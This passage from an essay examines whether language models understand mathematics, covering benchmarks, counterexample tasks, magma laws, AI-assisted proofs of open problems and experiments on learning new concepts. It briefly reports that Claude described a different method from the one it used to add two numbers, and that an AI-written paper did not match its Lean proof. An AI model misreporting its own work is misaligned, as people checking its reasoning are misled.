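Changing only the names hurts performance less. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tested five models on 68 problems from the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds up arithmetic from a few axioms. Li replaced names such as "add" with random strings so that a model couldn't guess what an operation did from its name. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less accurate, and all five took longer.

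These prompts also contained the theorems from earlier in the game, including basic facts about addition. That may be why DeepSeek-Prover-V2 coped with random names, while its 7-billion-parameter version lost 28 points on Tao's exercises. But the definitions on TaoBench were also new, so the two studies can't show how much each difference mattered.

Li points out that the renamed numbers still behave like numbers. A model might recognize them by their structure, though none of the models' outputs mentioned this. A stricter test would need entirely new axioms.

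### Finding counterexamples

Every increasing sequence of real numbers that has an upper bound converges. The statement becomes false if we drop the upper bound, as 1, 2, 3, … shows, or the word "increasing", as 0, 1, 0, 1, … shows. Someone who has only memorized the theorem's wording might accept either shortened version, since most of the words are still there.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Learning to Disprove*. They remove a condition from a theorem and ask a model for a counterexample and a Lean proof that it works. They use the method mainly to train models, but it could also supply near-misses for a test.

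Earlier models had trouble constructing counterexamples. *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known! Counterexample-Driven Conceptual Reasoning in Mathematical LLMs* (2025) introduced 1,216 university-level statements to settle with counterexamples, and found models particularly weak in topology and real analysis. In *Atomic Thinking of LLMs*, Kuang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were better at filling in missing parts of definitions, but even the commercial ones, including OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had trouble constructing counterexamples. A general weakness in advanced subjects doesn't explain this, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 82.7% on the harder ordinary problems in topology, against 53.4% for the best 7-billion-parameter model.

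In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 produce counterexamples to definitions of everyday concepts such as "friend" and "game". Five expert raters accepted an average of 32% of its counterexamples, while Claude accepted 60% of the same ones. A program can check a mathematical counterexample, so a similar test in mathematics need not rely on raters' judgment.

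### Laws for an operation nobody has named

Some recent tests come closer to invented mathematics. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two members to give a member of the set. A group is a magma that obeys extra rules. The problem is to decide whether an operation that obeys one law must also obey a second. Some cases are easy. For example, if $a ◇ b = a$ for all $a$ and $b$, then $((x ◇ y) ◇ z) ◇ w = x$, because each step drops the member on the right.

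In *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, Tao gives a harder one. Suppose that, for all $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$,

$$x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (z ◇ w) ◇ w.$$

The first law does not imply that $x ◇ (y ◇ x) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z$. For a counterexample, suppose ◇ is defined on the numbers 0 to 4 and every combination gives 0 except $2 ◇ 3 = 1$ and $1 ◇ 4 = 2$. Both sides of the first law then always equal 0, so it holds. But $2 ◇ (3 ◇ 2) = 2 ◇ 0 = 0$, while $(2 ◇ 3) ◇ 4 = 1 ◇ 4 = 2$, so the second law fails.

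Tao's Equational Theories Project has settled 22 million questions of this kind, with proofs checked in Lean. According to Tao's post, small, cheap models do about as well as a coin toss on them, and a page of advice raises their accuracy to between 55% and 60%. Cázares (2026), in *Less Is More*, found that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, without advice, got about 92% of the ordinary problems right but only 59.75% of 400 hard ones. Llama 3.3 70B got 52% of the hard ones. The strongest model in the organizers' own tests got 90.2% on hard problems.

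On the hard problems, gpt-oss-120b recognized 82.6% of the true implications but only 38.0% of the false ones. It answered "true" about 72% of the time, although slightly more than half of the implications were false. This looks more like a bias toward answering "true" than a judgment about each implication.

Even good scores on true-or-false questions can be misleading. One contestant wrote instructions that used no algebra and classified each problem by five surface features, such as the number of variables and the depth of the brackets. According to Cázares, these instructions scored 80% on one set of hard problems and 59% on another. Without any instructions, gpt-oss-120b also scored about 59% on such problems.

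The next stage of the competition therefore gives no credit for a bare answer. An answer of "true" must come with a Lean proof, and an answer of "false" with a magma that satisfies the first law but not the second (*A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication*, 2026). This rules out lucky guesses, but contestants may use ordinary search programs, and the solver described in *Rózsa* (2026) uses a language model only as an optional fallback. Researchers would learn something about a model only if it had to find the proof or the magma on its own.

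In a related task, *ALPS* (2026) gives models a single law and asks them either to prove that it forces the magma to have only one member or to find a larger magma that obeys it. For example, the law $x = y ◇ z$ allows only one member, because every $x$ has to equal the same combination. Some laws allow larger magmas, but only infinite ones. The solver can't write out a full table for an infinite magma, so they have to find a rule that defines the operation and satisfies the law. This can be very hard for people too. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) reports that its most difficult counterexample took several months.

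### What a better test would ask

Each of these tests still involves something familiar. Li's problems are about the natural numbers, and Tao's exercises redefine objects that every mathematician knows. The laws for magmas are less familiar, but the project has published its answers, so later models may have trained on them. A better test would use a structure that somebody had just invented and kept private. It would require examples as well as proofs and include false statements that closely resemble true ones.

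Tao's first law shows how this could work, although a real test would need an unpublished one. Suppose a researcher calls an operation "folded" if it obeys that law, and gives a model only this definition. The model might have to do the following:

- **Build an example.** The five-number operation above is folded. So is any operation that always gives 0, so the researcher should ask for one with at least three different results.
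- **Reject a near-miss.** If we also set $2 ◇ 4 = 1$, the operation is no longer folded, because $(1 ◇ 4) ◇ 4$ becomes 1 while $x ◇ (y ◇ 1)$ is still 0.
- **Separate two similar statements.** In a folded operation, $x ◇ (y ◇ z)$ has the same value whatever $x$, $y$ and $z$ are. The corresponding claim about $(x ◇ y) ◇ z$ is false, as the five-number example shows.

The true statement has a short proof. The right-hand side of the law contains neither $x$ nor $y$, so $x ◇ (y ◇ z)$ depends only on $z$. Call its value $g(z)$. Let $w$ be a combination $a ◇ b$. Anything combined with $w$ gives $g(b)$, so $(z ◇ w) ◇ w = g(b)$. By the law, it also equals $g(z)$. So $g(z) = g(b)$ for every $z$ and $b$, which means $x ◇ (y ◇ z)$ always has the same value.

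A model that had grasped the concept should do well on all three tasks, whether the researcher wrote "folded" or a random string. It would make more mistakes as the proofs got longer, but about as many as it makes in proofs of the same length that use familiar definitions. If it misinterpreted the definition, its mistakes should be consistent across tasks. For example, if it wrongly required $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$ to be different, it would do so both when building examples and when judging statements.

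A model that had learned only familiar wordings might restate the definition perfectly. But it would tend to offer textbook examples such as addition modulo 4, which isn't folded, and to accept statements because they sounded like theorems. It might build an operation and then deny that it was folded. Its scores would rise sharply if the researcher replaced the invented structure with a well-known one of equal difficulty.

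GPT-4o's inconsistency and gpt-oss-120b's bias toward "true" fit this second pattern. GPT-5.1's results in set theory are closer to the first, since it could often use definitions that differed from the standard ones. Its score still fell 13 points across all of Tao's exercises. Giving it the same supporting lemmas in both versions would show how much of that drop came from the new definitions rather than the longer proofs.

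## What do the research proofs of 2025 and 2026 show?

A model can't have memorized a solution that nobody had found, so open problems are a stricter test than textbook problems. Language models have solved many open problems, including the most famous one in mathematics. These results leave little doubt that models can use abstract concepts in new settings. They are weaker evidence on whether a model grasps why its own proofs work, partly because people guided some of the research and partly because mathematicians are still working out how the most important proof goes.

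### From contest problems to open ones

| Date | Result | Was the answer already known? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score | Yes, to the people who set them |
| February 2026 | More than half of the first ten First Proof problems | Yes, but the contributors had not published it |
| May 2026 | Disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture | No |
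| August 2026 | Ten results from OpenAI, including the first non-sofic group | No |
| September 2026 | The Navier–Stokes problem | No |
| November 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis | No |

The First Proof problems came from mathematicians' own research, and the contributors kept their proofs private. The organizers treated the first ten as an informal experiment and ran a second batch as a formal benchmark. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts graded answers from GPT-5.5 Pro and three systems built around language models. At least seven of the ten problems received a passing answer. For three problems, a system's argument differed from the contributor's, so the system was not just rediscovering the expected proof. Several answers used other people's results with so little credit that the same text from a person would count as plagiarism.

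The unit distance conjecture concerns the maximum number of pairs among $n$ points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. For example, the four corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side, with sides one unit long, form five such pairs. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than $n$, and an OpenAI model showed that it can grow faster than he thought. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

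The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. In September, OpenAI answered that it can. A month later, the company released hundreds of results at once. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Williams counts 706 and Quanta Magazine counted 377. Most of the results came from a single prompt.

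### What the Riemann proof had to show

The Riemann hypothesis limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. An illustrated guide by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), uses a running total over the primes and their powers:

$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y \log y + (1 + \gamma)\,y.$$

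Here $\Lambda(n)$ is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of the prime $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is about 0.577. If the hypothesis is true, $G(y)$ stays within about $0.046\sqrt{y}$ of $\log 2\pi$, which is about 1.838. For $y = 10$, only $n = 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8$ and $9$ contribute, and $G(10)$ is about 1.861. This differs from $\log 2\pi$ by 0.023, well within the limit of 0.146.

Each zero of Riemann's zeta function adds a wave to $G$. If the zero has real part $\beta$, the height of its wave grows like $y^\beta$. The hypothesis puts all the relevant zeros at $\beta = 1/2$. A zero at $\beta = 0.6$ would do little damage at first, but when $y$ is a trillion, $y^{0.6}$ is about 16 million and $\sqrt{y}$ is only a million. The proof rules out such zeros in three steps:

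1. Number theory supplies an upper bound. For any small $\varepsilon$, certain combinations of totals like $G$ stay below $x^{1/2 + 9\varepsilon}$ for every $x$ from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, and $Y$ can be as large as we like.
2. Analysis turns the bound into a fact about zeros. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the bound is $x^{0.59}$, which a zero at 0.6 would eventually break. A smaller $\varepsilon$ rules out zeros closer to 1/2.
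3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line. Since there are none to its right, there are none to its left.

Steps 2 and 3 use well-understood methods. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the upper bound.

### What Alpöge guided and what Claude supplied

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude for months before announcing it on November 20. He started from an analogous version of the hypothesis, proved long ago, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof of that version, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on functions that are zero many times over at the same point. For example, $(x - 3)^2$ is zero twice over at 3, because its derivative is zero there too. A whole number such as 9 has no derivative in this sense, so Stepanov's argument doesn't carry over directly.

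Alpöge had some ideas that got around this in a simpler setting and steered the work toward a similar situation for the primes. There, a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another, took the place of being zero many times over. Claude proposed a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, or about a thousand for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians the most. Claude also did much of the technical work in areas where Alpöge admits to having little expertise.

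Alpöge supplied the analogy and the direction, while Claude supplied at least one central idea and a great deal of the argument. This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude, and a full transcript would be better evidence. OpenAI's October results are better evidence in one respect, because a model that works from a single prompt gets no such steering. But Torres notes that when Kevin Buzzard described the proper checks for Lean proofs in November, nobody had yet run them on many of the October results.

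### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released only Lean code, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code has about 17 million lines, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. By the next day, the Lean community had confirmed the four things that Buzzard recommends checking:

1. **The statement is right.** The proof uses Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis.
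2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent programs compared the final theorem with a separate copy of Mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

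Other mathematicians ran their own checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independent checker accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the same checker went through the 1,484,729 declarations on which the results depend. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

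On November 25, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude released a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same theorems. To shorten the proof that much, the researchers or Claude had to work out which parts were unnecessary. Some of the reduction may come from denser code, though, since a more readable edition has about 300,000 lines.

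### Who can explain the proof?

By early December nobody seemed to have published a complete proof for human readers, but there were partial accounts. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, posted 164 pages the day after the announcement and 265 pages the day after that. He wrote them with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore follow the overall argument but has to rely on Lean for the hardest part.

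Naskręcki's guide divides the argument into fourteen components and links each one to the code. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Thorne, a number theorist, spoke about the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge on December 1. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote a popular account, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), at the request of Casey Dunn of Yale. It explains, for instance, that a certain sum over all whole numbers equals a product over the primes because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Textbooks explain this too, so explaining it clearly shows little about whether Claude understands the new proof.

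A written explanation can also be misleading. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result both as a Lean proof and as an ordinary paper. In October, according to Torres, the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two don't correspond. Verifying the code in Lean therefore doesn't establish that the paper's argument is correct. On a much smaller scale, Claude added 36 and 59 by one method and described another.

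People can write readable arguments that are wrong. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models.

### Two hundred ordinary conjectures

Famous results are a biased sample of what models can do, since companies announce successes but seldom failures. Jenne and colleagues therefore chose 200 conjectures at random, each from a different recent paper. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove or refute each one, gave the unresolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and gave those still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro. Each later model could see the earlier attempts. Together the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and left 75 conjectures unresolved. The typical first attempt cost 97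 cents.

No experts reviewed these answers. A new copy of the model that had produced each answer checked it, and these copies accepted 84% of the answers. This is a weak check, and the mathematician Najib Idrissi, who often uses models in research, describes a stricter one in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically. Idrissi doesn't treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because different models' errors aren't independent. Two copies of one model are even more likely to miss the same errors. Jenne and colleagues warn readers not to treat their figures as the share of open problems that models can solve.

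Most of the counterexamples were unremarkable, according to ratings that also came from the models. Of the first two models' counterexamples that passed the check, about 60% were objects that any specialist would try first, and the rest were standard constructions. GPT-6 Astra Pro found only six, but five of them required a non-obvious choice.

Many counterexamples also exploited loose wording. Suppose someone conjectured that every tree (a connected network without loops) has at least two end points. A single point counts as a tree but has no end points, so it refutes the conjecture as stated. The conjecture is true of all other trees, so the person who stated it would just add "with at least two points". The models in the study offered a single-point network as a counterexample to one conjecture and the one-member group as a counterexample to another.

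The models often seemed to notice that the wording was flawed. They noted that the counterexample refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and suggested a correction. They could therefore tell the literal question from the intended one, which is a real mathematical ability. They still answered the literal one, even though the prompt had told them to interpret each conjecture as intended. A mathematician who noticed such a slip would normally fix it and work on the intended problem.

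The proofs also varied in originality. Nine were for conjectures that a later paper had already settled, although in three of these the model also gave its own argument. Other proofs followed quickly from known results, and some looked original to the researchers, who were not specialists in the subjects. Seven of GPT-6 Astra Pro's eleven proofs built on partial results from the earlier attempts, so those attempts had made some progress. But an impressive failed attempt could also be a dead end. In one later attempt, the model reported that the central inequality in an earlier one was false.

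The models rarely introduced concepts of their own. 340 of the 410 responses and 47 of the 55 proofs contained no new definition. This fits the idea that models mostly work with concepts they already have, but it isn't strong evidence, because the study has no comparison with people, and mathematicians also write many short proofs without defining anything new.

### What models are good at

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers considered this question in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), a few days after OpenAI announced its ten results, which he calls extraordinarily impressive. One was an example of a group that is not sofic. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate its multiplication as closely as we like, and specialists had been unable to find a group that wasn't. Finding examples is one of the abilities in Avigad's bundle for the concept of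 a group.

Another result concerned how many people must be at a party to guarantee that some three of them all have the same relationship to one another. If any two people are either friends or strangers, the number is 6. With three kinds of relationship, it is 17. An OpenAI model proved that this number grows faster than exponentially as the number of kinds increases. Gowers had not necessarily expected to live to see this solved.

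Gowers rejects the idea that models are good only at finding counterexamples, and the random sample supports him. On the conjectures that two earlier attempts had failed to resolve, GPT-6 Astra Pro proposed nearly twice as many proofs as counterexamples. Gowers also doubted that models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because models work so fast that he would then have expected much more of a flood of results. OpenAI's hundreds of results two months later look a lot like a flood, which weakens that argument. His conclusion could still be right, because a model could solve many problems quickly and still be worse than people at, say, deciding which problems matter. Gowers expected any assessment made in August to go out of date quickly.

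### Do the proofs help people understand?

The public dispute has mostly been about whether Claude's proof helps people understand prime numbers, which is a separate question from whether Claude understands the proof.

In *After Math* (September 2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and reuse. They argue that a real solution must be both, and that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was only an answer. They also think that intelligibility alone is not enough. Their example is William Thurston's work on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, which contained a great insight, but critics complained that its incomplete proofs got in the way of other people's research.

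In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results of November 20 by how well people understand them. People can read the proof of the first, a result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. A new Navier–Stokes proof has a clear strategy but still needs a proper write-up. The Riemann proof comes last because it consisted only of Lean code. Writing in September about an earlier result on fluids, Tao (2026) mentioned that one of its authors had explained the key ideas to him over the phone. On the day the Riemann proof came out, nobody, including Alpöge, could have explained the whole proof in that way.

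Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Tao, made a broader complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had new insights, and other mathematicians spent years simplifying the ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts will replace this process. Tao (2026) warned a few days before the Navier–Stokes announcement that an AI solution could spoil that problem as a source of further advances.

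Cohn (2026) adds in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding often can't work out which question they need to ask, so a machine that only supplies answers would be less useful than it sounds.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but points out that standards for understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. An AI's proof may also take a whole community to understand. This is a fair reply to the complaint that no single person understands the Riemann proof. But the people who wrote the parts of the classification understood them at the time, and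 much of the Riemann proof has no such human author.

An answer that nobody understands can still be useful. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". Now that the hypothesis has been proved, the conclusions of all these theorems hold unconditionally.

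The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, and that no human being could claim to understand it. The Lean community answered the objection about correctness within hours, but understanding the proof will take much longer.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has neither awarded nor refused its million-dollar prize. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026), the institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expected the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It also wrote that its rules rest on both correctness and the acceptance "that flows from understanding". According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the rules require publication in a refereed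 journal or a similar outlet, a wait of at least two years and broad acceptance among mathematicians. The institute is therefore unlikely to award the prize before 2029.

None of this bears directly on whether Claude understands the proof. A person can understand a proof and write it up badly, and a later textbook account by mathematicians, however good, won't change what Claude understood in 2026. The medallists also write of "AI-conceived ideas", which suggests they think models can have ideas.

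### Did Claude understand its proof?

De Toffoli and Duede observe that no mathematician could have produced an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. The same may not hold for Claude, which can make far more attempts than a person. Lean rejects invalid steps immediately, so a system can overcome many obstacles by trial and error. But Lean can't determine which intermediate results are worth proving, and if Alpöge's account is right, Claude chose some of them.

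On the ability account, the proof is strong evidence of understanding. Claude's training data could have included all the tools but not this way of combining them. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, as Torres reports. Using that much theory correctly in a new setting meets the standard in Avigad's account, and Claude could not have done it by reciting definitions.

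It is harder to say whose ability this was. Avigad's account applies to groups as well as individuals, so we can safely credit the ability to Alpöge and Claude together. To find out what Claude can do alone, researchers could give a fresh copy of Claude the finished proof and ask it to extend the argument to the zeta functions of other number systems, which Alpöge expects to be possible. They could also ask it to use chains of theta lifts on an unrelated problem. They would have to test more basic skills in the same area separately, since a model can have some abilities without having others.

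On Hamami and Morris's plan account, the question is whether Claude knew what each part of the proof was for, and the evidence is mixed. Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain is evidence that it did, because the right length depends on what the lifts do in the argument. But Alpöge also describes a "book" of over 250,000 pages that Claude wrote about the proof. Its first theorem begins with the observation that a number other than 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2. Someone who grasped the plan and was writing for mathematicians would hardly begin there. Claude may have been asked for every detail, though, in which case the book shows little about what Claude could have left out.

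A direct test would ask Claude to name the few steps on which the whole proof depends, say what would fail without each, and outline the rest in a couple of pages. Experts could then compare its answer with their own. The test has to use models trained before human accounts of the proof become common, since later models could learn the plan from those accounts.

An especially revealing question would be where a proof of the Riemann hypothesis fails for the Davenport–Heilbronn function. This function, known since 1936, has the same kind of mirror symmetry as the zeta function, but some of its zeros lie off the critical line, so any correct proof must break down somewhere when applied to it. The stock explanation, which a model could easily have memorized, is that the function isn't a product over the primes. A model that understood the particular proof should be able to identify the component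 that fails, explain how it depends on the zeta function's product over the primes, and identify which other components still work.

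## Can a model go beyond the problems and concepts that people gave it?

Some critics argue that a model trained on human questions, notation and standards can only recombine what people gave it. People posed the Riemann hypothesis, for example, defined the function it concerns and decided what would count as a proof. In the most direct test of this argument so far, small models learned arithmetic without the number zero. They didn't work out how zero behaves on their own, but they learned it from a modest number of examples. Other systems have posed new research problems and rediscovered an important concept, though people chose their topics, data or starting vocabulary.

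### What the objection claims

The philosopher Philip Kitcher divided mathematical practice into five parts. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, use this list to ask what AI has changed. Each part has changed in the past:

| Part of the practice | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Language and concepts | Treating zero as a number |
| Accepted statements | Adding a newly proved theorem |
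| Accepted reasoning | Allowing proofs that rely on a computer |
| Important questions | Asking which equations have a solution formula, instead of seeking one formula for all of them |
| Standards and goals | Requiring exact definitions of limits |

The objection is that models only add statements, while people supply everything else. Hadari and Koberda make a milder claim about the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October 2026. They repeat a critic's question, "Where are the conjectures?", and judge that the release added many statements without comparable changes to language, questions or standards, but they see no reason why AI must be limited to adding statements.

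Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that current models can search for an object of a kind that the problem already names, such as a counterexample, but can't invent a new kind of object. Gangloff accepts that every new definition is built from existing pieces at some level, so recombining old ideas can't be the problem by itself. For example, mathematicians had all the ingredients for the definition of a group before anyone put them together.

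In Gangloff's view, a faster search through known kinds of object would never have produced Évariste Galois's idea of attaching a group to each equation. By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Some of these equations, such as $x^5 = 2$, can still be solved using only those operations, but no list of examples could explain which ones. Galois explained it by studying the structure of each equation's group.

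One reply is that mathematicians are trained in much the same way. They spend years working on other people's problems in other people's notation, and examiners mark their answers by existing standards. Most of them never introduce an important new concept, yet people still accept that they understand mathematics. Even if the objection is right, it shows only that models lack a rare ability.

Models would still differ from people in that people collectively developed mathematics with no one to teach them, while models were trained on mathematics that people had already developed. Researchers can test how much this matters by removing a concept from the training data and seeing whether a model arrives at it anyway.

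### Arithmetic without zero

Zeng and colleagues ran this kind of held-out concept test with zero. They started with a public collection of about 8 million web documents. They turned numbers below a million into words, so that "100%" became "one hundred percent", and discarded any text that still contained symbols such as "+" or "=". They used the remaining documents, roughly 45% of the collection, to train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of a small version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2.

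This filter removed mathematical notation but not the idea of zero. The text still contained words such as "zero" and "nothing", and the digits in common dates and times.

The researchers then trained the model on 10,000 problems with two to four single-digit numbers, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero never appeared in a question or as a complete answer, but it could be the last digit of a larger answer, as in 5 + 5 = 10. Similarly, the Babylonians had a mark for an empty place, which distinguished 3,601 from 61 in their base-60 notation, but they didn't treat it as a number. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta formally defined zero as a number in 628.

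The test problems all involved zero, such as 3 − 3 and 0 + 9 + 7. The model learned the ordinary problems, but its accuracy on the test problems did not improve. Models without language training also failed, as did one trained on unfiltered text.

The researchers analysed the mistakes from one training run. When the answer should have been 0, 59% of the wrong answers were −1 and another 12% were 1. When 0 appeared in the question, about three-quarters of the wrong answers would have been right if the 0 had been a 4 or 5. So the model was often only one away when the answer was 0, but it could not interpret the symbol 0 in a question. A person could have worked out the symbol's meaning from place value, since the 0 in 10 means that there are no ones.

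Next, the researchers added some problems with zero to the training set. With 64 of them, the language-trained model got over 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. A model without language training also improved but needed more examples to reach the same accuracy. Language training reduced the number needed by 48.5% on average.

The researchers repeated the first experiment with each of the other digits to find out whether zero was special. Models did best when the missing digit was 4, 5 or 6, and they had great difficulty with 9 and 1 as well as 0, although the paper's introduction says that they had no trouble with digits other than 0. In base 8, the hardest digits were 0, 7 and 1. The models seem to be better at filling a gap between familiar digits than at extending the range. If so, their trouble with zero may have little to do with the idea of nothing.

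Two larger models, with a billion parameters each, also failed. Because they had already been trained on ordinary arithmetic, the researchers gave them new symbols for all the digits. One of them, from Meta's Llama family, had been trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, which must have included zero many times. Its failure therefore shows that it couldn't connect a familiar idea to a new symbol without examples, and the smaller models' failure may show only the same limitation.

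All of these models were tiny by current standards and had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a leading model of 2026 could work out a missing concept.

### Fodor's argument

Zeng and colleagues connect their experiment to an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that nobody can learn a concept more powerful than the ones they already have:

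1. To learn a concept, you form a hypothesis about what it is and test it on examples.
2. You have to express the hypothesis in concepts you already have.
3. If those concepts can express the new one, learning it doesn't increase what you are able to think.
4. If they can't express it, you can never form the hypothesis.

Suppose a psychologist shows you objects and tells you which ones are "daxes", and you work out that a dax is anything small or red. On Fodor's view, you could already think "small or red", and you learned only that "dax" means this. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, explain how the argument extends to neural networks, since a network's design determines every setting its parameters could have and training only selects one.

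The zero experiment can't settle this dispute. The models learned zero from examples, but Fodor could reply that the right parameter settings were available from the start. Their initial failure doesn't support him either, because they also had trouble with 9, which is no more powerful a concept than 5.

Fodor concluded that nearly all our concepts are innate, including "carburetor". Many cognitive scientists find this absurd but disagree about where his argument goes wrong. Rule and Piantadosi reject the assumption that learning a concept must increase what a mind could express in principle. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can carry out every computation that any other machine can. If human minds are that general, they have no expressive power left to gain.

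In practice, though, minds have limited memory, and learning can extend what they are able to think. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at once can't form an idea that takes six. But if it names each half of the idea, it can combine the two names. Mathematical definitions work like this. Once we have the word "group", we can state a theorem about groups without repeating the laws that define one. A language model can do the same by writing a definition in its chain of thought and using the new word from then on.

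Fodor's argument was about people. If it is sound, no mathematician has ever learned a concept more powerful than the ones they already had, so the argument can't show that models lack something mathematicians have.

### Systems that set their own problems

Some AI systems generate part of their own training material. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof adapts the approach of AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems translated into Lean. At the 2024 olympiad, where it helped earn DeepMind's silver-medal score, it also generated variations of the contest problems and trained on those. People wrote the original problems, and Lean checked the proofs.

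There is no agreed way to score how interesting a mathematical question is, whereas a chess game has a clear winner. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore built a system that proposes conjectures to fit its data, tries to prove them, and uses the results to decide what to propose next. They tested it on a famous episode in the history of geometry.

In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that every polyhedron with $V$ vertices, $E$ edges and $F$ faces satisfies $V - E + F = 2$. A cube does, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame with mitred corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. The frame has a hole, and for a surface with $g$ holes the correct formula is

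$$V - E + F = 2 - 2g.$$

Mathematicians eventually used algebra to count the holes separately. Their method is part of homology, which describes a shape by numbers $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$. For surfaces like these, $b_0$ is the number of separate pieces, $b_1$ is twice the number of holes, and $b_2$ is 1 if the surface is in one piece. The combination $b_0 - b_1 + b_2$ always equals $V - E + F$. It is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 for the picture frame and 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 for the cube.

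The system had to arrive at both definitions and relate them, starting from data about surfaces and some linear algebra. It succeeded, but people had given it a lot of help. Its data were matrices that record which edges border which triangles, and the modern definition of homology is based on those matrices. Finding that way to represent a shape was a large part of the original discovery. The researchers also chose the vocabulary and knew which concept they hoped to see.

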